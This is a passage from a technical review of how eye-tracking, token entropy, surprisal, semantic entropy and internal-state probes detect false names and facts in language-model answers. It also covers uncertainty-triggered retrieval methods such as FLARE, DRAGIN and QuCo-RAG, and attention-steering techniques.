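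These differences may have little to do with quality. The preferred answers were much longer, and people may skim long answers, spending less time on each word. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" also came from the original raters, not from the participants whose eye movements the researchers recorded. Participants could skip questions they felt unqualified to judge, which removed some cases where a reader lacked the facts.

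It isn't clear whether a language model wrote the answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call them LLM-generated in their abstract, but took them from OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection they describe elsewhere in the paper as human-generated.

The second study definitely used model-written answers, from systems such as GPT-4 and Claude. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 38 students reading pairs of answers that averaged 65 words. Answers with higher surprisal had better ratings, which the researchers attribute to readers liking novel or informative text. But they added up surprisal over the whole answer, so every extra word increased it, and the result may reflect a preference for longer answers.

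Readers also made more backward eye movements on better-rated answers and viewed them for longer relative to their size on the screen, but spent less time fixating on them overall. The longer viewing time relative to size is hard to reconcile with the first study, in which readers spent less time per word on preferred answers. It also contradicts He and colleagues' prediction, although they report it as support for their hypothesis.

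Eye movements provided some information that surprisal lacked. On held-out data, surprisal alone explained 9.2% of the variation in ratings, and adding eye movements raised this to 12.5%. In pairs where the reader had a strong preference, a program picked the preferred answer 60.1% of the time from the text and its surprisal, and up to 63.9% of the time with eye movements added. Surprisal and fixation time were almost unrelated in these recordings, with a correlation of 0.07, which is consistent with each contributing something.

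Neither study measured whether the answers were true. People may prefer a detailed false answer to a short correct one, and without knowing which answers were false, we can't tell whether errors affected readers' eye movements.

### Reading to catch a false claim

*Eyes Show the Way* (Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) is the only study found so far that recorded eye movements on statements described in the paper as hallucinated. Five people each judged whether each of 500 claims agreed with the passage shown alongside it. The claims averaged 13 words and the passages 92. The five agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

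The readers first memorised the claim or its key elements, such as names and numbers. They then scanned the passage for a sentence with similar wording, compared it closely with the claim, and barely looked at the rest. In one published example, most fixations in the passage fell on the matching sentence, especially on the words needed to judge the claim. People in *OneStop* read similarly when they had a question in mind.

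Maharaj and colleagues used the recordings to help train a program that detects false claims. The program reached a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, the average of its success rates on false and accurate claims. This figure measures the program's performance, so it doesn't show whether people slow down at a false name in normal reading.

The false claims came from FactCC, a dataset whose creators automatically altered sentences from the passages, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, so they were not a language model's own mistakes either. A swapped name may be improbable in its sentence, whereas a model that invents a birthplace usually writes one to which it assigns a fairly high probability. The readers also knew that a claim might be false and had the correct information on the screen. Someone reading a chatbot's answer often has neither advantage, and no study found so far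 has recorded people reading a model's own inventions without them.

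## Token uncertainty and false names in model answers

Engineers have studied models' invented names, dates and numbers much more closely than reading researchers have, but they examine the models' probabilities and internal values rather than readers.

Most of the evidence concerns the claim that token uncertainty marks factual errors, so that a model is less certain at a false name than at a true one. This is easy to confuse with the claim that token uncertainty marks factual content, so that a model is less certain at names and dates than at other words.

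### Four kinds of next word

The table shows why the claims differ. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token. Dora Fenwick is an imaginary singer whose birthplace the model never learned.

| Case | Text so far | Probabilities for the next word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | Elvis Presley was born in the city of | "Tupelo" 0.9, "Memphis" 0.05, five other towns 0.01 each | 0.7 bits |
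| Unknown fact | Dora Fenwick was born in the city of | 32 towns, 1/32 each | 5 bits |
| Free choice of wording | The concert was a | 16 adjectives such as "huge" and "great", 1/16 each | 4 bits |
| Forced function word | Presley was one | "of" 0.99, "who" 0.01 | 0.1 bits |

A threshold of 3 bits of entropy would flag Fenwick's birthplace and the harmless adjective, but not Presley's birthplace. High entropy therefore doesn't identify the words that carry facts. Human readers, by contrast, tend to read names in general slowly.

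If we already know which words are birthplaces, entropy separates the two cases well. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. Context concentrates probability on a few tokens when the training data support a statement well. Without that support, probability spreads out and entropy rises.

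Even then, entropy is only indirectly related to truth. If one of the 32 towns is Fenwick's birthplace, the model will occasionally write the true name, even though the entropy is 5 bits. A model that had learned the wrong birthplace for Presley might give "Memphis" a probability of 0.9 and "Tupelo" 0.05, and the entropy would still be 0.7 bits. No study found so far has compared measured entropy across all four cases.

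### Labelling the names in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of the second claim in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked language models thousands of questions about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and told the models to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and references in each answer and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated.

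An entity counted as a hallucination if it was wrong in its sentence, even if it really existed. For example, "Memphis" would be a hallucination if given as Presley's birthplace.

The labels contain a fair number of errors, so a detector that was always right would appear to make mistakes when scored against them. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labeling procedure found 729 of them (81%) but wrongly flagged about 16% of the unaltered details.

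### Five ways to score a name

Obeso and colleagues compared several signals that might distinguish hallucinated entities from supported ones. For signals that score each token, they used the highest score within the entity.

The first signal is token entropy. The second is perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by the probability the model gave it. A token with a surprisal of $s$ bits has a perplexity of $2^s$, so perplexity and surprisal rank tokens in the same order. The study's main measure of success depends only on order, so the perplexity result is also a direct test of surprisal, though only for the most surprising token in a name rather than the whole name.

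Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning. The researchers cut off the answer just before the entity and had the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 then grouped the continuations that implied each other. If $p(c)$ is the share of continuations in group $c$, semantic entropy is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log_2 p(c)$$

Suppose six of ten continuations name Tupelo, some of them as "Tupelo, Mississippi", and the other four name Memphis. Continuations that name the same town count as one group, so the two groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. Ten continuations naming ten different towns would give 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

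A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as its input. The linear probe takes the list of numbers that represents a token in one late layer, $\mathbf{h}_i$, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

$\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers learned the weights from their labelled answers. A linear probe only monitors the model, so it doesn't change the text. The LoRA probe adds small trainable adapters to the preceding layers, much like those Škrjanec and Demberg used for biology and physics. It can detect more, but it changes the model's output somewhat.

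### Uncertainty compared with probes

The table gives each method's AUC (also called AUROC) for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Long factual answers, 8B | 70B | Long medical answers, 8B | 70B | Trivia answers, 8B | 70B |
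|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Every comparison in the long answers is between two entities, so harmless adjectives and function words don't affect the results. The uncertainty scores are all well above 0.5, which supports the claim that uncertainty indicates errors. But it indicates them poorly in long answers, and entropy, surprisal and uncertainty about meaning all give similar results.

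A detector with an AUC of 0.71 can still miss most false names. When the researchers set each method to flag 10% of the supported entities in the 70B model's factual answers, token entropy caught only 30% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 72% for the LoRA probe. If 20 of the 100 names in an answer were false, token entropy at this setting would flag about 6 false names and 8 true ones.

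Part of the probes' advantage may come from the labels. The same labeller produced the probes' training and test labels, whereas the uncertainty measures involved no training. The labeller was instructed to be sceptical of obscure details, and a probe could learn that tendency. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trivia labels came from known correct answers and the probes still did much better than entropy on trivia for the 70B model, although entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe for the 8B model.

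Probes also worked on text that their model had not written. When the researchers ran one model's LoRA probe on answers by other models, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for the model's own answers. A probe therefore can't depend only on the writing model's uncertainty between tokens. It may partly reflect how well a statement agrees with what the probe's own model has learned, which would make it closer than surprisal to a reader's validation. All the probes had more trouble with answers by larger models, perhaps because some of the true statements in them rely on facts that a small model hasn't learned.

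Asking the model whether a sentence in its answer contained a hallucination gave an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia, but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers.

### The first token of an invented name

Most of a name's surprisal falls on its first token, and so does most of the model's uncertainty about an invented name. Suppose the model writes that Fenwick was born in Greenville and splits the name into "Green" and "ville". Before "Green", its probability is spread over many towns, so the entropy is 5 bits. After "Green", the ending "ville" is easy to predict. For "Tupelo", entropy is low at both tokens. The two names therefore differ in entropy mainly at the first token.

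Snel and Oh (2025) measured this effect in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written question answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which the hallucinated passages are marked token by token. Three sizes of Llama 2 and a Mistral model had produced almost 6,900 such passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens. Snel and Oh recalculated the probabilities for every token.

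Entropy and perplexity had an AUROC close to 0.8 at the first token of a hallucinated passage in all four models, but at later tokens every signal was only slightly better than chance. Averaging over a whole passage would dilute the one informative score with several uninformative ones, which is a good reason to use the highest score, as Obeso and colleagues did. The result also varied greatly between responses, so a system that monitors a single answer can't rely on a clear peak.

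The 0.8 figure probably overstates how well entropy detects errors. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with all other tokens, including function words and the ends of words, where entropy is usually low. A passage that begins with a name or adjective might have higher entropy than these even if it were true. A fairer comparison would be between the first tokens of false names and those of true names. The closest available figures come from Obeso and colleagues, who compared entities only with other entities in long factual answers and found 0.71 to 0.74 for token entropy.

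The informative token isn't always the first. In "born in 2002", another example from Obeso and colleagues, only the final "02" may be wrong. Almost any living person was born in a year that starts with "19" or "20", so a model can predict the first half with high confidence even when its prediction of the second is very uncertain. In an invented full name, the first name and surname may also be separate choices. To allow for such cases, the researchers trained their probes to give a high score to at least one token anywhere in a hallucinated entity.

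### Short answers

When a question asks for a single name, the first token of the answer is usually the first token of the name. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether this token is enough to predict if an answer is right. They had the model write its most probable answer, skipped any spaces, punctuation or opening such as "Answer:", and took the 100 most probable candidates for the first token with content. They rescaled the probabilities of these candidates to add up to 1 and calculated

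$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the candidates and $K$ is 100. This first-token confidence is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 candidates are equally likely. With the probability split evenly between two towns it is 0.85, and with 32 equally likely towns it is 0.25.

They compared it with agreement among repeated answers. For semantic agreement, the model answers once normally and ten more times with random sampling, and a second model determines how many of the ten mean the same as the first answer. The table shows the average AUROC for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each answering 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA.

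| Signal | Answers needed | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Semantic agreement | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Confidence the model states as a number | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

Over both collections, first-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820 and semantic agreement 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and collection, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as roughly equal. But first-token confidence takes much less computation. Combining it with semantic agreement raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so the first token apparently provides most of the information about the model's uncertainty that eleven answers do.

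This study and the one by Obeso and colleagues both tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA. Token entropy had an AUC of 0.94 in Obeso and colleagues' study, while first-token confidence had an AUC of only 0.79 in this one. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Obeso and colleagues asked every question five times and kept only those that the model always got right or always got wrong. This removed the questions with mixed results, where uncertainty is least informative about any particular answer, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

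### Entropy across a whole answer

Detectors have usually averaged the many entropy values in a long answer. Villani and colleagues tested whether the full distribution contains more information. They collected 500 answers from each of ten models on eight sets of questions, which gave 80 experiments. The questions included facts, arithmetic and reading comprehension. They used GPT-4.1-nano to judge which answers were hallucinated.

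For each experiment, the researchers pooled the entropies of all tokens in the faithful answers, did the same for the hallucinated ones, and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 experiments. After the researchers removed the difference in averages, the difference in shape was significant in all 80.

The differences were small. The median gap was 0.10, so even at the entropy value where the two groups differed most, the share of tokens below that value differed by only 10 percentage points. Pooling tokens from hundreds of answers makes such small gaps statistically significant. The difference in shape is also less surprising than it sounds, because entropy can't fall below zero and many tokens in any answer are almost certain. Uncertainty about a few names will therefore stretch the upper end of the distribution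 without moving the rest.

This is still a good reason to look at the highest value as well as the average, and Villani and colleagues built a detector that does so. Their Calibrated Entropy Score compares an answer with the token entropies in a reference set:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \times F(h_{\max})}$$

$F$ is the share of reference tokens with an entropy at or below a given value, $\bar{h}$ is the answer's average entropy, and $h_{\max}$ is its highest. If 64% of the reference tokens are at or below $\bar{h}$ and all of them are at or below $h_{\max}$, the score is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 1} = 0.8$.

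The practical gain was slight. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models with results for every question set in the main comparison, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. It was higher than the AUROC of simple average entropy in 10 of 16 cases, and the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.021. The researchers used the same answers to build the reference set and to test the detector, so performance on new answers could be a little worse. Still, the score did about as well as several methods that need many answers to each question.

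### Confident falsehoods

Every method based on the spread of probability fails when a model assigns high probability to a false answer. If its training text often gave Memphis as Elvis Presley's birthplace, the model may give "Memphis" nearly all the probability, and measures based on the first token, the average or the maximum will all look normal. Villani and colleagues point out that if the entropies of true and false answers have the same distribution, no test based on entropy can tell them apart.

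Asking a model the same question again doesn't help if it repeats the same wrong answer. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines questions to which a model gave answers with the same meaning every time. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The published scores imply that about 44% of these repeated answers were wrong for Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese questions, and between 14% and 25% in the other three combinations of model and dataset.

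Ma and colleagues measured a model's confidence by averaging the raw scores it gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two tokens with scores of 10 and 8 get the same probabilities, about 0.88 and 0.12, as two tokens with scores of 5 and 3. The researchers suspected that this discards useful information, because raw scores may be higher on questions the model saw more of in training. On questions where the model repeated the same answer every time, the average raw score reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. This is better than semantic entropy, which can only reach 0.5 on these questions, but most confident errors would still go undetected.

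Probes have a better chance of detecting false names in principle, because internal values may contain information that never affects the choice of token. But the studies don't report separately how well probes detect false names that the model gave a high probability. If a model has learned a false fact, its internal values may be the same as for a true one.

### Several valid continuations

Uncertainty can also be high when nothing is wrong, because a model may split probability between wordings that state the same fact, such as "huge" and "great", or "Tupelo" and "the town of Tupelo". Semantic entropy solves this problem for short answers by grouping answers with the same meaning. First-token confidence does not solve it, and Gabriel and Wang suggest that its advantage is smaller on TriviaQA partly because the answers there are longer and more varied.

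The problem is harder in long answers, because the text before a name often leaves open which fact comes next. "Presley was born in" can continue with "Tupelo", "Mississippi" or "1935". All three are true but differ in meaning, so a model that knows all three could still have high semantic entropy at that point. A trivia question determines which fact the answer should state. This may be one reason the AUC of semantic entropy was 0.81 or higher for trivia but at most 0.72 for the long answers.

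Probes also perform worse on long answers. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the amount of training data.

Some errors in long answers don't involve a false name. In one example from Obeso and colleagues, a model attributed a failed ratification in the US Senate to Senator Henry Jackson's opposition. The Senate and the senator are real, so if the statement is false, the error is in how it connects them. Similarly, no single word made the Statue of Liberty sentence in the Leiden experiments false. The labeller sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but there may be no one token at which the model's uncertainty should rise.

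### How often leading models guess

The need for these detectors depends on how often models answer when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with the benchmark AA-Omniscience. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models must answer in their own words and without tools. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

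When the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark appeared, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64% (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

The leading models of late 2026 have much more factual knowledge, but some still guess more than half the time when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

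Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. The same calculation for GPT-5 on the original benchmark gives 49%, but the comparison is rough because the company has since revised the questions.

These rates don't measure how certain the models were, so they don't show whether entropy would have exposed the guesses. A low rate could make the remaining errors harder to detect. If a model declines to answer whenever its probability is spread over many names, the false names it still writes will mostly be ones it gave a high probability. No study found so far has tested this on the leading models of late 2026. The detection experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, most of them small.

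## Using uncertainty and other signals to steer generation

A detector that flags a doubtful name in a finished answer leaves the reader to check it. If the signal is available while the model is still writing, a program can look the fact up, make the model rely more on a particular passage, or choose a different token. Several of these methods use the model's "attention", which is different from a reader's attention.

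### Attention in readers and in transformers

Reading researchers usually infer attention from the eyes, on the assumption that people attend more to words they look at for longer. In a transformer, attention is a set of weights. Each attention head compares the current token $i$ with every token $j$ up to that point and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

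Here $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the head computes from the two tokens. If three tokens have comparison scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages information from the tokens in these proportions.

A reader looks at one place at a time and skips many words, while the smallest GPT-2 processes every token and has 144 attention heads, each with its own attention weights. A high attention weight means that a later token draws heavily on an earlier one, which is more like looking back at a word than fixating on it for a long time.

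The evidence linking attention weights to human fixations is mixed. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, describe one study that found clear differences between last-layer weights and fixations, and two that found strong correlations in early layers. They also cite work showing that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, so a high weight doesn't prove that a token mattered.

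They used gradient saliency instead, which measures how much a small change in each input token would change the model's score for the right answer. The eye-movement data came from people who were judging film reviews or looking for relations stated in Wikipedia sentences, and the models did the same tasks. Saliency in a fine-tuned BERT had a rank correlation with each word's share of reading time of 0.61 for the reviews and 0.53 for the Wikipedia sentences.

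Some of this correlation may come from word length. Wu and colleagues added up the saliency of all the tokens in a word, which favours long words, and people also look at long words for longer. An untrained BERT with random parameters still reached a correlation of 0.24 on the reviews, though only 0.08 on the Wikipedia sentences. The correlation was also lower for individual readers, averaging 0.41 on the reviews, and was no higher for readers who did the task well.

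Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective*, found that GPT-2's attention values matched fixations better in middle and upper layers than in the lowest ones, which conflicts with the strong early-layer results. They also report that people looked longer at words that GPT-2 gave a higher probability (a correlation of 0.33 with first-pass time in ordinary reading). Studies of surprisal, many of them with GPT-2, have consistently found the opposite, and so did Wang and colleagues with five simpler language models. An accidental change of sign would explain the GPT-2 result, so that result is weak evidence that the model processes text as people do.

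### Looking something up in the middle of an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation adds documents from a search to the model's context. The simplest systems search once, using the user's question. A long answer may need facts that the question doesn't mention, so later systems determine when to search again as they write.

An influential early method is FLARE, from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It works one sentence at a time:

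1. The model writes a provisional next sentence.
2. If every token has a probability above a threshold, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the program removes the least probable tokens and searches with the rest, or has a model turn the doubtful words into a question.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the search results in its context.

Removing the doubtful words before searching matters because they may be wrong. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, although he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence could return pages about the wrong university.

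FLARE's trigger is equivalent to a surprisal threshold, since a token with a probability below 0.5 has a surprisal above 1 bit. It therefore has the weakness described earlier, that a harmless choice of adjective can trigger a search. This is more likely in longer sentences. If each token has a 2% chance of falling below the threshold for harmless reasons, a 30-token sentence will trigger a needless search 45% of the time.

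The method still helped GPT-3.5, the model of the time. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining two facts, GPT-3.5 answered 28% of questions correctly without searching, 39% with a single search and 51% with FLARE. Jiang and colleagues found that running searches for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well. On yes-or-no questions about common knowledge, results got worse when more than half of the sentences triggered a search, because irrelevant documents disrupted answers that would have been right. FLARE did not significantly improve short dialogue replies or open-ended explanations.

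DRAGIN, from Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tries to ignore uncertainty that doesn't matter. It gives each token the score

$$S_i = H_i \times a_{\max}(i) \times s_i$$

$H_i$ is the entropy before token $i$, $a_{\max}(i)$ is the largest last-layer attention weight from any later token to token $i$, and $s_i$ is 0 for common function words and 1 for everything else. When a token's score exceeds a threshold, the program searches using the words that token attended to most.

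In the previous section, Dora Fenwick's invented birthplace had an entropy of 5 bits and the harmless adjective had 4. Suppose the maximum weight from later tokens is 0.4 for the town and 0.1 for the adjective. Multiplying entropy by weight gives scores of 2.0 and 0.4, so a threshold of 1 catches only the town, whereas a threshold of 3 bits on entropy alone would catch both. Surprisal alone would also pick different positions from DRAGIN. The disadvantage of DRAGIN is that it can't score a word until later tokens have been generated.

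### One question and three triggers

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, tested these methods on newer models and proposed a trigger that uses counts of names in training text instead of the model's uncertainty. Before the model starts, the program checks how often the names in the question occur in a collection of about 4 trillion tokens, and searches if the average count is below 1,000. After each sentence, it extracts pairs of names that the sentence connects and searches if any pair never occurs together within 1,000 tokens in that collection.

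The paper traces the three methods through one example question, "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?" The director is Xawery Żuławski, and his mother is Małgorzata Braunek.

| Method | First version of the answer | What triggered a search | Search query | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Director Igor Maslennikov, mother Svetlana | A low-probability token | Igor Maslennikov | "Unknown" |
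| DRAGIN | Director Igor Maslennikov, mother Natalia Maslennikova | High entropy at "Natalia" | Igor Maslennikov mother | Natalia Maslennikova |
| QuCo-RAG | Director Xawery Żuławski (after a search), mother Anna Żuławski | A rare film title, then two names that never occur together | The question, then "Xawery Żuławski mother" | Małgorzata Braunek |

In one example, DRAGIN searched one fact too late. The model named the wrong director with low entropy, and its entropy rose only when it had to name that man's mother. DRAGIN then searched for the wrong person's mother, and the answer stayed false. In another example, DRAGIN assigned high uncertainty to "II", which the model had copied from the question, and low uncertainty to the name of a wrong director.

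The next table shows the share of questions that a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered correctly. HotpotQA also requires combining facts. ETC and SeaKR are more recent methods that use the model's uncertainty.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.5% | 24.4% |
| One search before answering | 28.9% | 29.7% |
| FLARE | 26.2% | 15.3% |
| DRAGIN | 28.5% | 19.5% |
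| ETC | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| SeaKR | 29.6% | 26.2% |
| QuCo-RAG | 41.7% | 35.0% |

None of the four methods based on uncertainty clearly beat a single search at the start, and FLARE and DRAGIN gave worse answers on HotpotQA than no search. Min and colleagues ran the rival methods from their published code, and thresholds that suited older models may not suit newer ones, so the comparison could be somewhat unfair to those methods. But the pattern held across three sizes of OLMo 2 with few exceptions. QuCo-RAG also improved GPT-5-chat from 50.1% to 59.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what text that model was trained on.

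Uncertainty worked best for moderately common names. For names that occurred at most ten times in the training text, FLARE and DRAGIN searched but did only about as well as no search. For names in the middle range, they were competitive with QuCo-RAG. Min and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is informative for these names because the model has partly learned facts about them. With very common names, the model may be confident and wrong.

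Technical terms triggered many unnecessary retrievals. On questions about medical research, FLARE raised accuracy from 55.2% to 63.4% but processed about 517 tokens per question. QuCo-RAG reached 66.4% with 55 tokens. Min and colleagues attribute FLARE's higher token count to retrievals triggered by biomedical vocabulary. The Potsdam students also slowed down at technical terms, even in their own field, but retrieval triggered by such terms is mostly unnecessary.

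Checking facts by counting names can miss errors. "Elvis Presley" and "Memphis" must occur together in many documents, so QuCo-RAG would accept the false statement that Presley was born in Memphis. It can also raise a false alarm when a text uses another form of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City". The index of training text takes up about 28 terabytes of disk space, but a lookup takes only milliseconds.

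Researchers have also tried to improve the timing of uncertainty-based triggers. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* argues that a trigger based on low confidence may fire after an error has spread, as the Maslennikov example illustrates. Its method, ETC, tracks changes in entropy from token to token, so a rise from 0.5 to 1 to 2 bits could prompt a search before entropy reaches a fixed limit. ETC could not have helped with the wrong director if entropy there never rose.

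*L-RAG* (2026) starts with a summary of a document and fetches more only if the average entropy over the first few tokens of the answer is high. Averaging prevents a single noisy value from triggering a search, but it also weakens the evidence from the first token of an invented name.

Entropy also combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, as *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. A search can supply a missing birthplace but can't settle a choice between "huge" and "great". Semantic entropy separates the two kinds better but takes 5 to 10 times as much computation. The paper describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal values in under a millisecond per token. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.82 with the full calculation.

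### Making the model attend to a chosen passage

A model can also have the right fact in its context and not use it. Someone might paste in a long article about Elvis Presley, ask where he was born, and still get "Memphis" instead of "Tupelo". Attention steering raises the attention weights on a chosen part of the context during generation, without retraining the model.

Zhang and others introduced the first of these methods, PASTA, in 2023. It scales down the attention that selected heads give to everything outside the chosen passage, typically to a hundredth of its original value. Suppose the sentence with Presley's birthplace gets 10% of a head's attention and the rest of the article gets 90%. PASTA cuts the 90% to 0.9%, then rescales both shares to add up to 100%, which raises the sentence's share to about 92%.

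Attention heads differ in what they do, so PASTA first finds the useful ones. According to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), it runs the model once for every combination of example, layer and head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need more than a million runs for 1,000 examples, the most the original PASTA study used for a task. The 2026 paper also found that PASTA's recommended scaling made a model worse on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Forcing nearly all of a head's attention onto one passage may keep the model from using other information it needs.

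Later methods avoid some of this work. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes SpotLight, which steers every head and adds just enough attention for the passage to reach a target share. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) introduces SEKA, which changes the lists $\mathbf{k}_j$ for the chosen tokens before the model computes any weights. Choosing where to steer takes one to two minutes with SEKA and about two hours with PASTA. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) mentions a related method that subtracts the model's learned bias toward certain positions in a long context.

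These methods determine how to steer, but not which passage to steer towards. In most of the experiments, that passage is the user's instruction or question. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a fixed choice is not enough for long reasoning, because the relevant text changes from step to step. Its method, ATAR, selects new tokens and a new steering strength as the reasoning proceeds, and it outperformed a version that always steered towards the original question.

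Surprisal would rarely select the same passages, because they need to be relevant to the question. In the festival example, a steering method would have to choose the predictable "Sunday" over the surprising "Kestrel". Attention steering therefore resembles the behaviour of the *OneStop* readers who knew the question in advance, although it changes how strongly later tokens draw on a passage rather than reading time.

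These methods have no trigger that could raise a false alarm, but they can highlight the wrong text. If the highlighted sentence wrongly gives Presley's birthplace as Memphis, steering makes the model more likely to repeat the error. It would be more natural to combine the approaches, using uncertainty to decide when the model should look for a document and attention steering to make sure it uses the one it finds.

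### A signal from factual recall

Surprisal and entropy depend only on the model's final probabilities. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead look for a signal in the layers where a model retrieves facts. Earlier research located much of this retrieval in the feed-forward modules of the middle layers. These modules process each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens.

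Ryu and colleagues switched off the feed-forward modules in seven neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much less probable the right answer became. The drop was greatest for layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B. With these layers fixed, the signal for a candidate token $v$ is

$$\delta_t(v) = \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p_{\text{off}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

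where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $p_{\text{off}}$ is the probability with the layers switched off. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the signal is the increase in the token's surprisal when the model loses those layers. The table gives invented values for four words from earlier examples.

| Word | Probability, all layers | Probability, layers off | Surprisal | Signal |
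|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tupelo", a fact the model has learned | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 bits | 4.5 |
| "Greenville", an invented birthplace for Fenwick | 0.03 | 0.015 | 5.1 bits | 0.7 |
| "huge", a free choice | 0.06 | 0.05 | 4.1 bits | 0.2 |
| "of" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 bits | 0.02 |

Surprisal is highest at the invented town and the adjective, while the signal is highest at the known fact. In all three models, the measured signal was high at names, numbers and answers and close to zero at function words. It comes closer than surprisal to marking factual content. Entropy is unsuitable for that purpose, as discussed in the previous section.

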